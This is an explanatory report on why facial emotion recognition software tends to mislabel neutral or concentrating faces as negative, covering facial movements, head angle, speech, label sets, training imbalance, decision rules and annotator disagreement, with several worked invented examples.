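Neither of the two facial movements in happiness appears in another emotion's row. Happiness is also often the only positive class, as in FaceReader, according to Noldus' *FaceReader methodology note*. A classifier can therefore give a polite smile, a proud smile and a broad grin the same correct label, but it has to pick the right one of several classes for an unpleasant expression.

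Mouth movements can also be easier for software to measure. *FERA 2017* (2017), a benchmark for detecting facial movements (action units) from nine camera views, reports how well its organisers' reference program did. In the best view for each movement, F1 was 0.81 for raised lip corners, 0.24 for lowered lip corners and 0.06 for lowered brows. Rare movements tend to have a low F1, and lowered brows were rare in these recordings, but the program also often detected them when they were absent. In one view, it was right about the brows in only 18.5% of frames. In another, its accuracy of 93.6% and its F1 together imply that the brows were lowered in at most about 6.5% of frames. If they were equally rare in the first view, the program must have wrongly detected lowered brows in at least three quarters of the frames.

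*Real-time Facial Expression Recognition "In The Wild"* (2020) reports a similar weakness in a later system, which captured the mouth, jaw and cheeks well but had trouble with the brows and eyelids. It recognised happiness, fear, surprise and disgust better than neutral, sadness and anger. Fear did unusually well, so the ranking of emotions depends partly on which movements a program measures reliably.

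Holzmann (2026) found the more usual ranking in *FaceReaderi tapsus emotsioonide aratundmisel*, a test of FaceReader with 108 volunteers who imitated, expressed, exaggerated or suppressed emotions. In the best condition for each category, accuracy was 65% for happiness and 59% for neutral, but only 7% for sadness and 3% for fear.

### Fear and surprise, anger and disgust

A fearful face without its lowered brows and stretched lips looks surprised, so people mistake fear for surprise much more often than the reverse. In *Face masks impair facial emotion recognition and induce specific emotion confusions*, people mistook fear for surprise in about 25% of cases, but surprise for fear in only about 4%. When a mask covered the mouth, they mistook fear for surprise 57% of the time and recognised it only 38% of the time. Similarly, *Foveal processing of emotion-informative facial features* found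 that people made this mistake less often when they looked directly at the mouth.

Software also mistakes fear for surprise in children's faces. *Whose Face Is It Anyway?* (Hallmen, Kampa and André, 2026) tested five networks trained mainly on adults. On one set of 1,192 photographs, the networks on average labelled 56% of the fearful children surprised and 38% fearful. All five tended to make this error.

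Angry and disgusted faces both have a raised upper lip and often a raised chin. In the tests by Krumhuber and colleagues, FACET labelled 19% of angry faces as disgusted, and more than 28% in three of the 14 collections. The resemblance doesn't always lead to this error, however. In the study of children, the five networks labelled an average of 34% of angry faces as disgusted, ranging from 0% to 63%.

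In a system that reports only positive, neutral and negative, labelling an angry face "disgust" doesn't change the result, because both emotions count as negative. But labelling a fearful face "surprise" hides a negative state if the system counts surprise as neutral or positive. Fear is therefore a common source of missed negative states, but it is unlikely to make the system report a negative state that isn't there.

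### Lowered brows and narrowed eyes during learning

Lowered brows are part of anger, fear and sadness, but not of happiness or surprise. A person who lowers their brows for another reason therefore shows part of a negative expression. *A Psychological Guide to Upper Face Botulinum Toxin Injections*, a review of what the muscles of the upper face do, lists many such reasons, including concentration, confusion, scepticism, pain, physical effort and even triumph.

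*Artificial intelligence analysis of facial movements and satisfaction in online medical lectures* (Miya, Akaishi and colleagues, 2026) measured how often these movements occur while people learn. The researchers recorded 78 medical students during a lecture on sore throats, which half watched live and half watched as a recording. OpenFace 2.0 detected individual movements during the first ten minutes. The table gives the average number of minutes for each movement.

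| Movement | Typical of | Live lecture | Recorded lecture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowered brows (4) | Anger, fear, sadness | 5.81 | 5.35 |
| Tightened lids (7) | Anger | 4.98 | 4.83 |
| Raised upper lids (5) | Anger, fear, surprise | 4.34 | 4.10 |
| Tightened lips (23) | Anger | 2.74 | 3.40 |
| Raised lip corners (12) | Happiness | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| Raised cheeks (6) | Happiness | 0.14 | 0.25 |

The software detected lowered brows more than half the time and a smile for about 13 to 15 seconds. Yet students who saw the lecture live rated it 4.65 out of 5, and those who saw the recording rated it 4.42. Students with more brow lowering were no less satisfied. Miya and colleagues did not run an emotion classifier, so we don't know how many of these students it would have labelled angry. A good rating also doesn't prove that a student felt well throughout.

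The figures for the brows are also suspicious. The standard deviation between students was 4.0 minutes in the live group and 4.3 in the other. On a scale from 0 to 10 minutes with these averages, the maximum is about 5, which would require every student to have lowered brows either all the time or never. OpenFace must therefore have detected lowered brows almost continuously in some students and hardly at all in others. Concentration comes and goes, so it is unlikely to explain this pattern alone. The natural position of a student's brows, the camera angle and detector errors probably contributed.

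Electrode recordings show that mental effort can activate the frown muscle. *Pupil dilation as an index of effort in cognitive control tasks*, a review, describes how the muscle responds when a task becomes more demanding. Researchers also use this muscle to measure negative feeling. Effort and negative feeling are hard to separate because a difficult task can also make people anxious.

Brow lowering carries some information about negative states. Grafsgaard, Wiggins and colleagues (2013), in *Automatically Recognizing Facial Indicators of Frustration*, found that it was associated with frustration during learning. D'Mello and Graesser (2014) connect a furrowed brow with confusion, which arises when people meet something that doesn't fit what they know. A system that reacts strongly to lowered brows could therefore detect most frustrated students but also give negative labels to many who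 are only thinking. That would produce high recall and low precision for the negative class, as in Kar and colleagues' tutor, and would fit the "poker face" that Dragut and colleagues suspected in their robot study. Neither the tutor study nor the robot study published brow measurements, so this remains a hypothesis.

Narrowed eyes are similarly ambiguous. In *Facial Features for Affective State Detection in Learning Environments*, McDaniel, D'Mello and colleagues linked tightened lids to confusion when the brows were also lowered, but to delight when the student was smiling with an open mouth. Someone squinting at small print narrows their eyes without smiling, so a classifier detects a movement typical of anger.

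### Faces that resemble an emotion at rest

A face can resemble an emotional expression without moving. In *Structural resemblance to emotional expressions predicts evaluation of emotionally neutral faces*, Said, Sebe and Todorov (2009) asked people to judge the personality of strangers from photographs of neutral faces, then ran the same photographs through a classifier trained to detect emotional expressions. The faces that people judged positively tended to resemble happiness, those they judged negatively resembled disgust and fear, and those they found threatening resembled anger.

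The classifier and the human judges apparently responded to some of the same features, such as low brows or a mouth that turns down at rest. The experiment only measured degrees of resemblance, so it doesn't show that the classifier would have labelled the threatening faces "angry". In Lewinski's test on actors with neutral faces, FaceReader's neutral score averaged 90%, which suggests that the structure of a resting face alone rarely changes the label of a well-lit frontal photograph.

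Anger and sadness need only a small push, because mild versions of both look much like a neutral face. *Facial expression recognition based on local region specific features* (2016) tested a classifier with and without a neutral class. With the six emotions alone, it recognised 92.9% of angry and 98.3% of sad faces. When the researchers added neutral, these figures fell to 82.3% and 83.3%, mainly because the classifier confused both emotions with neutral. Where the classes lie this close together, naturally low brows can move a neutral face into the angry class, just as a weak frown can leave an angry face in the neutral one. (Older faces are a related case, since the models tested in *Bridging the gap in FER* (2025) more often took their neutral expressions for sadness or anger.)

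An unusual resting face matters more in live use than in a test that includes each person once, because the person can be given the same wrong label repeatedly, as happened to some of Howell and colleagues' participants.

### Head tilt and camera height

Tilting the head changes how the brows and mouth look even if no muscle moves. Because the face is curved, a horizontal line across it seems to curve up at the ends when seen from above and down at the ends when seen from below. From above, the mouth therefore looks more like a smile, but the brows also seem closer to the eyes, as in a frown.

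Kappas, Hess and colleagues (1994), in *Angle of Regard*, tested which of these effects matters more to human observers. They filmed four actors with neutral, happy and disgusted faces from straight ahead, from 40 degrees above and from 40 degrees below, and 16 students rated the clips. The students rated faces filmed from above as more negative and those filmed from below as more positive. The researchers had expected a neutral face to look happier from above, because they thought the mouth would influence the ratings most. The effect varied in size between actors, perhaps because deep-set eyes make the brows look lower. In a second experiment with a rotating line drawing, people again relied more on the upper half of the face.

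Later work supports the role of the brows. In five studies with 1,517 participants, Witkower and Tracy (2019) found in *A Facial-Action Imposter* that people with neutral faces looked more dominant when they tilted their heads down while looking straight ahead. The tilt made their brows look lowered and V-shaped. The Association for Psychological Science's *Downward Head Tilt Can Make People Seem More Dominant* adds that the effect remained when participants saw only the eyes and brows, and disappeared when these were covered. The participants judged dominance, though, which is not the same as anger.

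The same viewing angle can make one face look sadder and another look more positive. *The Mysterious Noh Mask* examined a mask from traditional Japanese theatre, whose expression seems to change as the actor moves. When the mask tilted upwards, which showed it from below, participants saw raised inner brows, lowered lip corners and a raised chin, all signs of sadness. In the experiment by Kappas and colleagues, real faces looked more positive from below.

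None of these experiments ran emotion software on the tilted faces. A program that relies on the brows might make the same error as people, while one that measures the mouth more reliably than the brows might detect a faint smile in a face seen from above. The second possibility would fit the live studies with cameras above the screen, where the main label was neutral or joy rather than anger.

There is better evidence that large head angles make facial movements harder to detect. According to the abstract of *Deep Learning for Facial Action Unit Detection Under Large Head Poses*, earlier detectors performed much worse once the head turned by more than 15 to 20 degrees. Across the nine views in the 2017 benchmark, F1 for raised lip corners ranged from 0.26 to 0.81. The program found the face in every frame of the worst view, so a system can return a label even when it misses the smile.

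Newer tools can handle larger head rotations. *Py-Feat*, an open-source toolkit, performed fairly well on rotated faces in a test with 12 people, although its detection of four facial movements, including raised lip corners, dropped substantially at 45 degrees. *Automated facial expression measurement in a longitudinal sample of 4- and 8-month-olds* found that a version of FaceReader for babies did almost as well at 20 to 30 degrees as at smaller angles. The standard version accepts faces turned up to 30 degrees by default, according to Noldus (2026). A slightly high webcam is therefore unlikely to prevent smile detection by itself, but a student who also bends over a notebook may turn their face well beyond 30 degrees.

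### Speech

Talking opens the mouth, and software often mistakes an open mouth for surprise. In the study by Hallmen, Kampa and André, the five networks correctly labelled 69% of children with closed mouths and 46% of those with open mouths. The two groups showed different emotions, which explains part of the gap, but 10 to 21 percentage points remained after the researchers adjusted for this. When the networks mislabelled a child with an open mouth, the wrong label was "surprise" 65% of the time.

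The researchers then sorted the photographs into thirds by how far the jaw had dropped, as estimated by one of the programs. On average, 7% of the networks labelled a photograph "surprise" in the third with the least jaw drop, 21% in the middle third and 51% in the third with the most. The children were posing in these photographs, but talking also lowers the jaw. In videos of children's spontaneous reactions, the largest facial movements came from talking and moving about, so choosing the frame with the most movement did not improve the results.

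Open mouths therefore lead mainly to false surprise, which Kar and colleagues' tutor would have counted as neutral. But speakers also move their brows. PsyPost (2016) describes research on a "not face", the furrowed brows, pressed lips and raised chin that people make when they express disagreement. The researchers found it among speakers of English, Spanish and Mandarin and users of American Sign Language, who made it in rhythm with their words. All three movements also occur in expressions of anger, although a person can disagree calmly. *Botulinum Toxin Treatment for Depression* recounts an experiment in which just pronouncing one German vowel contracted the frown muscles.

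### Calm, interest and contentment

When people feel good without smiling, the software has little to detect. The medical students were satisfied with their lecture but smiled for only a few seconds in ten minutes, and those who smiled more were not more satisfied. Of the seven movements that Miya and colleagues examined, only blinking was related to satisfaction, and only in the live lecture. Blinking isn't part of any standard emotion class, and the result could be due to chance because the study made so many comparisons.

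The standard classes also have no label for calm, contentment or interest. "Neutral" is the best available label for a calm or contented face, but it counts as an error if the student reports a positive feeling. An interested student with lowered brows may be labelled angry, because lowered brows match the anger class.

How much this matters depends on how common these states are. When the psychologists Paul Rozin and Adam Cohen had students observe each other in familiar situations, the students often reported confusion, concentration and worry. *Confusion, concentration, and other emotions of interest* (2003), a commentary on their study, argues that this method exaggerated how common the three states are. They are probably more common in a mathematics lesson than in daily life, so a tutor's users may be especially likely to show states that the standard classes leave out.

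### Correcting for a person's resting face

Software can partly correct for an unusual resting face by comparing a person's expressions with their own baseline. FaceReader can analyse pictures in which the person looks neutral and treat any emotion it finds there as a personal bias. Noldus gives the example of a person whose neutral face has an anger score of 0.3, so the program should report anger only above that value. FaceReader can also use the person's average expression as the baseline, updating it continuously during the session.

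The invented example below subtracts a baseline from a student's anger score. The student scores 0.30 at rest, and the last column shows the result if the baseline is taken while the student is already concentrating.

| Moment | Uncorrected anger score | Baseline of 0.30 (at rest) | Baseline of 0.50 (concentrating) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resting | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Concentrating | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.00 |
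| Annoyed | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.20 |

The resting baseline removes the false anger at rest but leaves some of it during concentration. The other baseline removes it in both cases, but also halves the remaining score for real annoyance. Something similar may have happened in *Perception of Discrete Emotions in Others*, which used electrodes to measure people's facial reactions to pictures of emotional faces. After baseline correction, frown muscle activity seemed to fall for most kinds of pictures, although the researchers had expected it to rise for angry and fearful faces. They suspect that participants were already frowning with attention during the baseline. A continuously updated average would also gradually treat a student's frustration as their normal expression if it lasted the whole session.

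The available tests show only small gains from baseline correction. In the study by Skiendziel and colleagues, calibration improved FaceReader 7's accuracy by one percentage point. The scoring left out neutral, so the study couldn't show whether calibration stops the software from labelling resting faces as angry. Kaur and colleagues counted "spikes", where an emotion's score rose above the office worker's own average for the day. These spikes matched the workers' diaries barely better than the strongest emotion did. A spike also had to reach a minimum score, so this small gain doesn't isolate the effect of baseline correction.

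Adjusting a network to a group of people has worked much better. Hallmen, Kampa and André retrained only the last layer of each network, which turns measured features into emotion labels, on photographs of both children and adults. One network's accuracy on other children from the same collection rose from 61% to 87%, and the share of open-mouthed faces it mislabelled as surprised fell from 38% to 7%. Data from 10 to 25 children produced most of the gain. The earlier layers evidently already captured the relevant differences between expressions, but the last layer had drawn the boundaries between emotions in the wrong places for children's faces.

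The improvement mostly did not carry over to other collections of children's photographs, and it required labelled photographs. Developers would probably need labelled recordings of students using a particular tutoring program to correct it in the same way, including examples of concentration that look like anger.

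## How do the label set, the training data and the decision rule favour negative labels?

Most systems have four negative labels (anger, disgust, fear and sadness) but only one clearly positive label. When researchers merge the labels into positive, neutral and negative, this imbalance raises the score for negative states, even if the software recognises negative expressions no better than before. Some real systems also use decision rules that add negative labels, for example by ruling out "neutral" as an answer. The training data more often works against negative labels, because photographs from the internet show many happy and neutral faces but few fearful or disgusted ones.

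### Four negative classes and one positive class

In this invented example, a system labels 100 angry faces.

| | Anger | Disgust | Sadness | Fear | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels for 100 angry faces | 55 | 20 | 10 | 5 | 10 |

Suppose a system labels 55 of 100 angry faces as anger and 35 as disgust, sadness or fear. Its recall for anger is 55%. If researchers pool the four negative classes, those 35 faces also count as correct, and recall rises to 90%. Pooling doesn't raise recall for happiness, because happiness is usually the only class in the positive group. If recall for happiness is 85%, and the other negative emotions also reach 90% when pooled, happiness is 30 points ahead of anger with seven classes but 5 points behind "negative" with three, although the system's output hasn't changed.

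Pooling also raises the score that a program can reach by guessing. A program that picks one of seven labels at random answers "negative" 57% of the time (4/7) and "happiness" 14% of the time (1/7). We can allow for this by calculating how much of the distance between guessing and a perfect score the system covers:

negative: (0.90 − 0.57) / (1 − 0.57) = 0.77

happiness: (0.85 − 0.14) / (1 − 0.14) = 0.83

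By this measure, happiness is ahead again.

Pooling the negative emotions into one class hides errors that real systems make, such as FACET labelling angry faces disgusted. But it helps only when a system confuses negative emotions with each other. In Küntzler and colleagues' study, Microsoft's system gave negative labels to 20% of the film stills, although 49% were negative. Its pooled recall was therefore at most 41%, less than half its 85% for happiness. *Can CNNs Accurately Classify Human Emotions?* (2023) describes a network with only three classes that still did best on positive images, correctly labelling about 91% of them, 80% of negative images and 39% of neutral ones.

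In Dragut and colleagues' robot study, the label set could account for the overall share of negative labels, but not for how many of them were disgust or anger. The network's possible labels were apparently six emotions, four of them negative, with no neutral option. Random labelling would have produced about 27 negative labels in 40 conversations (40 × 4/6), and the network produced at least 25. But only about 13 of the random labels would have been disgust or anger, compared with 25 of the network's.

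### Is surprise positive or neutral?

When researchers pool the labels, they have to decide where to put surprise. The next example is also invented.

| Reference label | Labelled happiness | Labelled surprise | Labelled neutral | Labelled negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 happy faces | 95 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| 100 surprised faces | 5 | 80 | 5 | 10 |
| 100 neutral faces | 5 | 5 | 70 | 20 |

If surprise counts as positive, recall is 90% for positive faces (180 of 200) and 70% for neutral ones. If surprise counts as neutral, recall rises to 95% for positive faces and 80% for neutral ones (160 of 200), although the system's labels are the same. The higher neutral score comes mostly from surprised faces, and the system still labels 20 of the 100 truly neutral faces negative.

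Studies classify surprise differently. Kaur and colleagues counted it as positive in their office study, while Kar and colleagues counted it as neutral in their mathematics tutor, MathBuddy. FaceReader leaves it out when calculating valence. Scores for "neutral" or "positive" are therefore not directly comparable across such studies.

### When negative states are rare

Even a modest error rate on neutral faces produces many false alarms if most faces are neutral. Take an invented recording of 1,000 frames.

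| True state | Frames | Share labelled negative | Frames labelled negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 100 | 80% | 80 |
| Neutral | 850 | 20% | 170 |
| Positive | 50 | 10% | 5 |
| Total | 1,000 | | 255 |

The system finds 80% of the negative frames, but only 80 of its 255 negative labels are correct, a precision of 31%. Nearly all the false alarms come from neutral frames. To make half of the negative labels correct, the developers would have to cut the error rate on neutral frames from 20% to about 9%.

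The same system would look much better on a typical test set balanced across seven classes, because four of those classes are negative and pooling them makes most of the images negative. With 300 images per class, 1,200 are negative and 300 are neutral. If surprise is left out, the error rates above would give 960 correct negative labels and 90 false ones, a precision of 91%.

It is hard to know how rare negative states are in daily life, because many published counts come from the software itself. *Event-Level Emotion Recognition in the Wild Using Deep Facial Expression Analysis* (2026) reports that climbers were mostly labelled neutral, and rarely fearful, disgusted or angry. The paper also suggests that software may label a concentrating climber neutral or mildly angry, so these counts may not match what the climbers felt or showed. Human coding is a better guide, and in Burgess and colleagues'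 home videos of parents, the coder labelled only 4% of frames negative. If software had the error rates from the invented recording, only about 17% of its negative labels in such videos would be correct.

When negative states are rare, precision for them falls without the software leaning towards negative labels. Rarity can't explain MathBuddy's low precision for negative states (57%), because about half of its messages were negative according to the corrected labels.

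### Training sets full of smiles

A network learns how common each class is in its training images, and it tends to predict a common class when a face is ambiguous. AffectNet has more than 30 times as many images of happiness as of disgust, according to *Semi-Supervised Facial Expression Recognition based on Dynamic Threshold and Negative Learning* (2026). Training on such an imbalance should make a network miss negative emotions rather than over-detect them.

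Agarwal and colleagues found signs of the same problem in vision-language models. The models often labelled disappointment as sadness but hardly ever labelled sadness as disappointment. If the two emotions simply looked alike, the models should confuse them in both directions. The companies behind the models don't disclose how often each emotion appears in the training data, so the researchers used the frequency of the English emotion words in books as a substitute. Across eleven emotions, word frequency correlated with F1 at 0.79 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.80 for Qwen2.5-VL. This is weak evidence by itself, because happiness is both a common word and an easy expression to recognise.

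In a more direct and convincing test, the researchers retrained two video networks on about 1,500 clips, with the same number for each emotion, and ran a similar experiment with Qwen2.5-VL. The models then spread their labels more evenly and recognised rare emotions better, although the video networks had only a sixth as many training clips as before. Much of this improvement would not show in a score that pools the negative emotions, because disappointment and sadness would count as the same label. Whether a model leans towards or away from negative labels depends mostly on how often neutral and happy faces appear in training.

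### What rebalancing does

Developers can counteract an uneven training set by showing the network pictures from rare classes more often. Kırbız (2026), in *Improving Facial Emotion Recognition through Dataset Merging and Balanced Training Strategies*, merged three collections totalling 39,134 pictures: 34% were neutral, 26% happy, 3% fearful and 2% disgusted. In the balanced version, the chance of selecting a picture during training was inversely proportional to the size of its class.

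The table compares training with and without this balancing. The last column is recall divided by precision, which equals the number of predicted labels per true case. A value above 1 means the emotion is over-detected.

| | Recall (%) | Precision (%) | Labels per true case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happiness | 92.0 → 90.3 | 89.7 → 89.2 | 1.03 → 1.01 |
| Neutral | 87.9 → 86.2 | 80.6 → 80.4 | 1.09 → 1.07 |
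| Anger | 75.8 → 77.4 | 80.9 → 80.6 | 0.94 → 0.96 |
| Disgust | 79.0 → 81.6 | 80.0 → 84.9 | 0.99 → 0.96 |
| Sadness | 57.2 → 59.4 | 72.5 → 67.7 | 0.79 → 0.88 |
| Fear | 62.8 → 62.8 | 80.7 → 84.5 | 0.78 → 0.74 |

Balancing made the network slightly less likely to recognise happy and neutral faces and slightly more likely to recognise angry, disgusted and sad ones. The expected trade-off was clearest for sadness, which the network labelled more often but with lower precision. In this test, balancing reduced the under-detection of negative emotions overall, but the network still gave every negative label less often than it should have. Balancing did not raise overall accuracy.

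Another method keeps the training images unchanged but gives errors on rare classes more weight. Ipinze Tutuianu, Liu and colleagues (2024) compared two versions of it in *Benchmarking deep Facial Expression Recognition*. The "simple" version sets each class's weight to the size of the largest class divided by the size of that class. In RAF-DB, which has 5,957 happy faces and 355 fearful ones, an error on a fearful face counts almost 17 times as much as one on a happy face. The "conservative" version caps the weight at 3.

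The researchers trained their networks on RAF-DB, FER2013 or AffectNet and tested them on BTFER, a new set with 300 pictures in each of seven classes. They collected the pictures with image searches such as "Asian men happy", removed unsuitable results by hand and cropped the faces. The search terms apparently supplied the labels, so some labels may match a website's caption rather than the expression an observer would see.

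The best network labelled 66% of the BTFER pictures correctly. The two weighting methods differed most for networks trained from scratch on small pictures. One such network, trained on 48 × 48 pixel pictures from RAF-DB, scored 38% on BTFER with simple weights and 51% with conservative ones. With 224 × 224 pixel pictures, the scores were 55% and 57%. A network first trained on a large general image collection scored 52% with either method on the small pictures. Very large weights may make a network memorise the few fearful faces in its training data, which would explain why limiting the weights sometimes helps.

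These experiments can't show whether weighting leads to more negative labels, because the comparison has no unweighted version and no separate results for each emotion. Some of the published figures also conflict. On a balanced set, average recall must equal accuracy, but the paper gives them as 0.38 and 0.47 for one network.

### Rescaling the scores for a different setting

Developers can also leave the network unchanged and correct its scores for the place where they use it. *Shift Happens* (2021) describes this correction, which follows from Bayes' theorem:

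rescaled score of class k = score of class k × (share of k in use / share of k in training), divided by the sum of these products over all classes

In the invented case below, a developer trains a three-class network on equal numbers of angry, disgusted, fearful, sad, neutral and happy faces, so two thirds of the training faces are negative. The network then analyses the earlier 1,000-frame recording, of which only 10% is negative.

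| | Negative | Neutral | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network's score | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Share in training | 0.667 | 0.167 | 0.167 |
| Share in use | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.05 |
| Share in use / share in training | 0.15 | 5.10 | 0.30 |
| Score × ratio | 0.120 | 0.765 | 0.015 |
| Rescaled score | 0.13 | 0.85 | 0.02 |

The correction changes the label from negative to neutral, although the network's score for negative was 0.80. A slightly tense face is good evidence of a negative state when two thirds of all faces are negative, but weak evidence when only a tenth are. The correction also mislabels some truly negative faces as neutral.

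The formula works only if the faces within each class look the same in training and in use. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation* (2021) includes this condition in its definition of the problem. The condition could easily fail in a classroom. If the neutral faces in training were relaxed and the students are frowning at an equation, the neutral class differs between training and use in appearance as well as frequency, and rescaling corrects only for frequency.

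The developer also needs to know how common each class is in use. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) names two main ways to estimate this without labelling the new faces. One uses error rates from an earlier test. In the 1,000-frame recording, the system labels 25.5% of frames negative. If the developer knows that it labels 80% of negative frames and 19.4% of all other frames negative, the true share of negative frames is:

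(0.255 − 0.194) / (0.80 − 0.194) = 0.10

The other method, expectation-maximisation, starts with a guess at the shares. It then rescales all the scores, takes their averages as the next guess, and repeats these two steps until the shares stop changing.

Rescaling is harder with a general vision-language model not trained on the task. *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (2026) points out that the formula then needs the class shares implied by the model's own scores, which can differ from those in its training data. The paper also notes that rescaling can't recover a label missing from the list of possible answers, because its score is zero. Rescaling therefore couldn't make the robot's network answer "neutral" if it had no such label.

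Training on too many negative faces may have contributed to the negative labels in the tutor and robot studies, but neither study compared networks trained on different mixes of faces.

### From scores to a label

The rule that turns scores into a label can matter as much as the scores. Suppose a system scores a face 0.40 for neutral, 0.20 for anger, 0.18 for sadness, 0.12 for disgust, 0.05 for fear, 0.03 for happiness and 0.02 for surprise. If the developer picks the highest-scoring label and then groups the labels into broader categories, the result is neutral. If the developer first adds up the scores for the four negative emotions, the total is 0.55 and the result is negative.

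*AffectFlow-DINO* (2026) shows how much the decision rule can affect results in a real system. The network assigns frames from everyday videos to the usual seven classes or "other". With the highest-score rule, its F1 was 0.04 for fear and 0.17 for sadness. The developers then gave each class its own weight before choosing the highest score, without retraining the network. F1 rose to 0.33 for fear and 0.28 for sadness, while happiness stayed at 0.53. The network had evidently learned something about fearful faces that the unweighted rule almost never used.

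The gain would probably be smaller on new videos, because the developers chose the weights on the same frames they used for scoring. Fear was more common in those frames (8.1%) than in the training data (3.4%), and neutral was less common (12.2% against 26.5%). The rescaling formula alone would multiply the fear score by 2.4 and the neutral score by 0.46, so a shift towards fear was appropriate for these frames. Where fear is rare, the same weights could cause the system to label other expressions as fear.

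The standard threshold for detecting single movements can make the same network miss signs of negative emotion, just as the highest-score rule made it miss fear. The network reports a movement when its score is above 0.5. At that threshold, F1 was 0 for lowered lip corners, a sign of sadness, and 0.005 for tightened lips, a sign of anger. Choosing a separate threshold for each movement raised these figures to 0.11 and 0.19.

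### Neutral as whatever is left over

In many networks, neutral is a class with its own score. In AFFDEX 2.0, Bishay and colleagues instead calculate seven emotions from facial movements and treat a face as neutral only when all seven are absent. The seven include contempt, which brings the number of negative emotions to five.

With such a rule, a false alarm for any emotion removes the neutral label. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the toolkit wrongly detects each of the seven emotions in 5% of neutral faces, and that these errors are independent. Only 70% of neutral faces would keep their label (0.95^7). It would detect joy in 5% of them and at least one of the five negative emotions in 23% (1 − 0.95^5). To guard against such errors, the toolkit subtracts points for opposing movements, so a smile lowers the anger score. Bishay and colleagues report no accuracy figures for neutral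 faces, so this effect is only a possibility in AFFDEX 2.0.

Removing neutral from the possible answers has a clearer effect. In Kaur and colleagues' office study, it made negative labels more common than positive ones. Of the seven remaining emotions, five counted as negative and two (happiness and surprise) as positive, so choosing among them at random would give a negative label 71% of the time.

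Some developers use a separate program to remove neutral faces before the emotion model runs. *Facial expression recognition based on local region specific features* recommends this because adding a neutral class made anger and sadness harder to recognise. It also warns that the first program has to be very accurate, since its errors carry over into the next step. If it misses a neutral face, the emotion model has to give that face one of six emotion labels, four of which are negative.

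### One happy score against the strongest of four

FaceReader's valence score also treats positive and negative emotions differently. Valence is the happiness score minus the highest of the scores for sadness, anger, fear and disgust, according to *FaceReader 10*, a page from Noldus' manual for the program. If happiness is 0.8 and the highest negative score is 0.1, valence is 0.7.

On a face with little expression, all five scores may be close to zero and vary slightly by chance. If they vary independently and to the same extent, one of the four negative emotions will score highest four times out of five, which makes valence negative. The scores may not vary this way in practice. In the parents' home videos, FaceReader labelled most neutral frames positive, so a strong happiness score can outweigh this effect.

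The order of the calculation also matters when researchers average valence over time, as in this invented example with two moments.

| | Happiness | Anger | Sadness | Valence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First moment | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.0 | −0.1 |
| Second moment | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.2 | −0.1 |
| Average of each score | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 |

Averaging the two valence scores gives −0.1, while averaging the emotions first and then calculating valence gives 0. The first method can never give a higher result than the second, because it subtracts whichever negative emotion is strongest at each moment.

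### Long recordings and brief expressions

A system that analyses video must also combine the labels from many moments into one. Suppose it checks a neutral student's face 20 times, and each check has an independent 5% chance of wrongly giving a negative label. A rule that reports a negative state if any check is negative would be wrong in 64% of such recordings (1 − 0.95^20). A rule that picks the most common label would almost never be wrong in these recordings, but it would miss real frustration that lasted only a few seconds.

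MathBuddy's face channel may have worked somewhat like the first rule. Errors in successive frames are rarely independent. If software labels a person's resting face sad, it may do so in most of the 20 checks, and the most common label would then also be wrong.

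## Who decides which label is correct, and how much does the situation matter?

For most large image sets, between one and ten people look at each picture and choose an emotion from a list. They often disagree. Agreement is highest for happiness and lowest for either neutral or contempt, depending on how agreement is calculated. People can also misread a face when they see it without its situation. In photographs of tennis players, observers could not tell winners' faces from losers' until they also saw the body.

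### How a picture gets its label

For AffectNet, Mollahosseini and colleagues hired annotators at the University of Denver, gave each three training sessions and reviewed their practice labels. The budget covered only one annotator per image, except for 36,000 images that two people labelled to measure agreement. Annotators had eleven options: the six basic emotions, neutral, contempt, "none", "uncertain" and "non-face". "None" was for states not on the list, such as boredom, tiredness, confusion and focus.

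The two people who made the FER2013 set gave its photographs their first labels, according to *A comparative study of emotion recognition methods using facial expressions* (2022). In *Training Deep Networks for Facial Expression Recognition with Crowd-Sourced Label Distribution*, Barsoum, Zhang and colleagues (2016) had ten online workers relabel every image to produce FERPlus. They had first tried stopping as soon as two workers agreed on an emotion, but the labels weren't good enough.

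Researchers tested how many raters an image needs by having ten people label each of 10,000 images and treating the majority choice as correct. The majority choice of three raters matched it for only 46% of the images, compared with about 67% for five raters and above 80% for seven. Some of this rise is automatic, because the smaller groups were apparently drawn from the same ten raters, so larger groups included more of the votes they were compared against.

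When raters disagree about an image in FERPlus, researchers usually take the most common vote as the correct label. *A comparative study of emotion recognition methods using facial expressions* also drops every image whose most common vote was "unknown" or "not a face", which removes some of the hardest pictures from the test.

AffectNet has two labels for each of 36,000 images. When the two labels disagreed, the researchers kept the one that matched the search term used to find the image, if either did. This settled 29.5% of the disagreements, and the researchers chose at random for the rest. They had searched for emotions but never for neutral faces, so the search-term rule could settle a split between "angry" and "neutral" only as "angry". Search terms are also poor evidence of what a face shows. Annotators labelled 12% of the pictures found by searching for anger as angry and 30% as happy.

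### Which faces do raters disagree about?

AffectNet's two annotators chose the same label for 60.7% of 36,000 images. The first column of figures below, from Mollahosseini and colleagues' table of agreement, gives the share of images with each label from one annotator that got the same label from the other. The last column is a rough estimate of the same share starting from the other annotator's labels, assuming that the 36,000 images had the same mix of labels as the whole collection.

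| Label | Other annotator agreed (%) | Estimate in the opposite direction (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Happiness | 80 | 88 |
| Sadness | 70 | 52 |
| Disgust | 68 | 40 |
| Contempt | 67 | 25 |
| Surprise | 67 | 48 |
| Anger | 62 | 53 |
| Fear | 61 | 36 |
| Neutral | 51 | 58 |

In the published figures, which start from the first annotator's labels, neutral has the lowest agreement and contempt looks about average. Starting from the second annotator's labels instead, neutral has the second-highest agreement and contempt the lowest, because contempt is rare. Both annotators chose it for about 270 images, but the second also chose it for about 680 that the first had labelled neutral or happiness. These estimates are approximate, since the same calculation gives an overall agreement of 65% instead of 60.7%.

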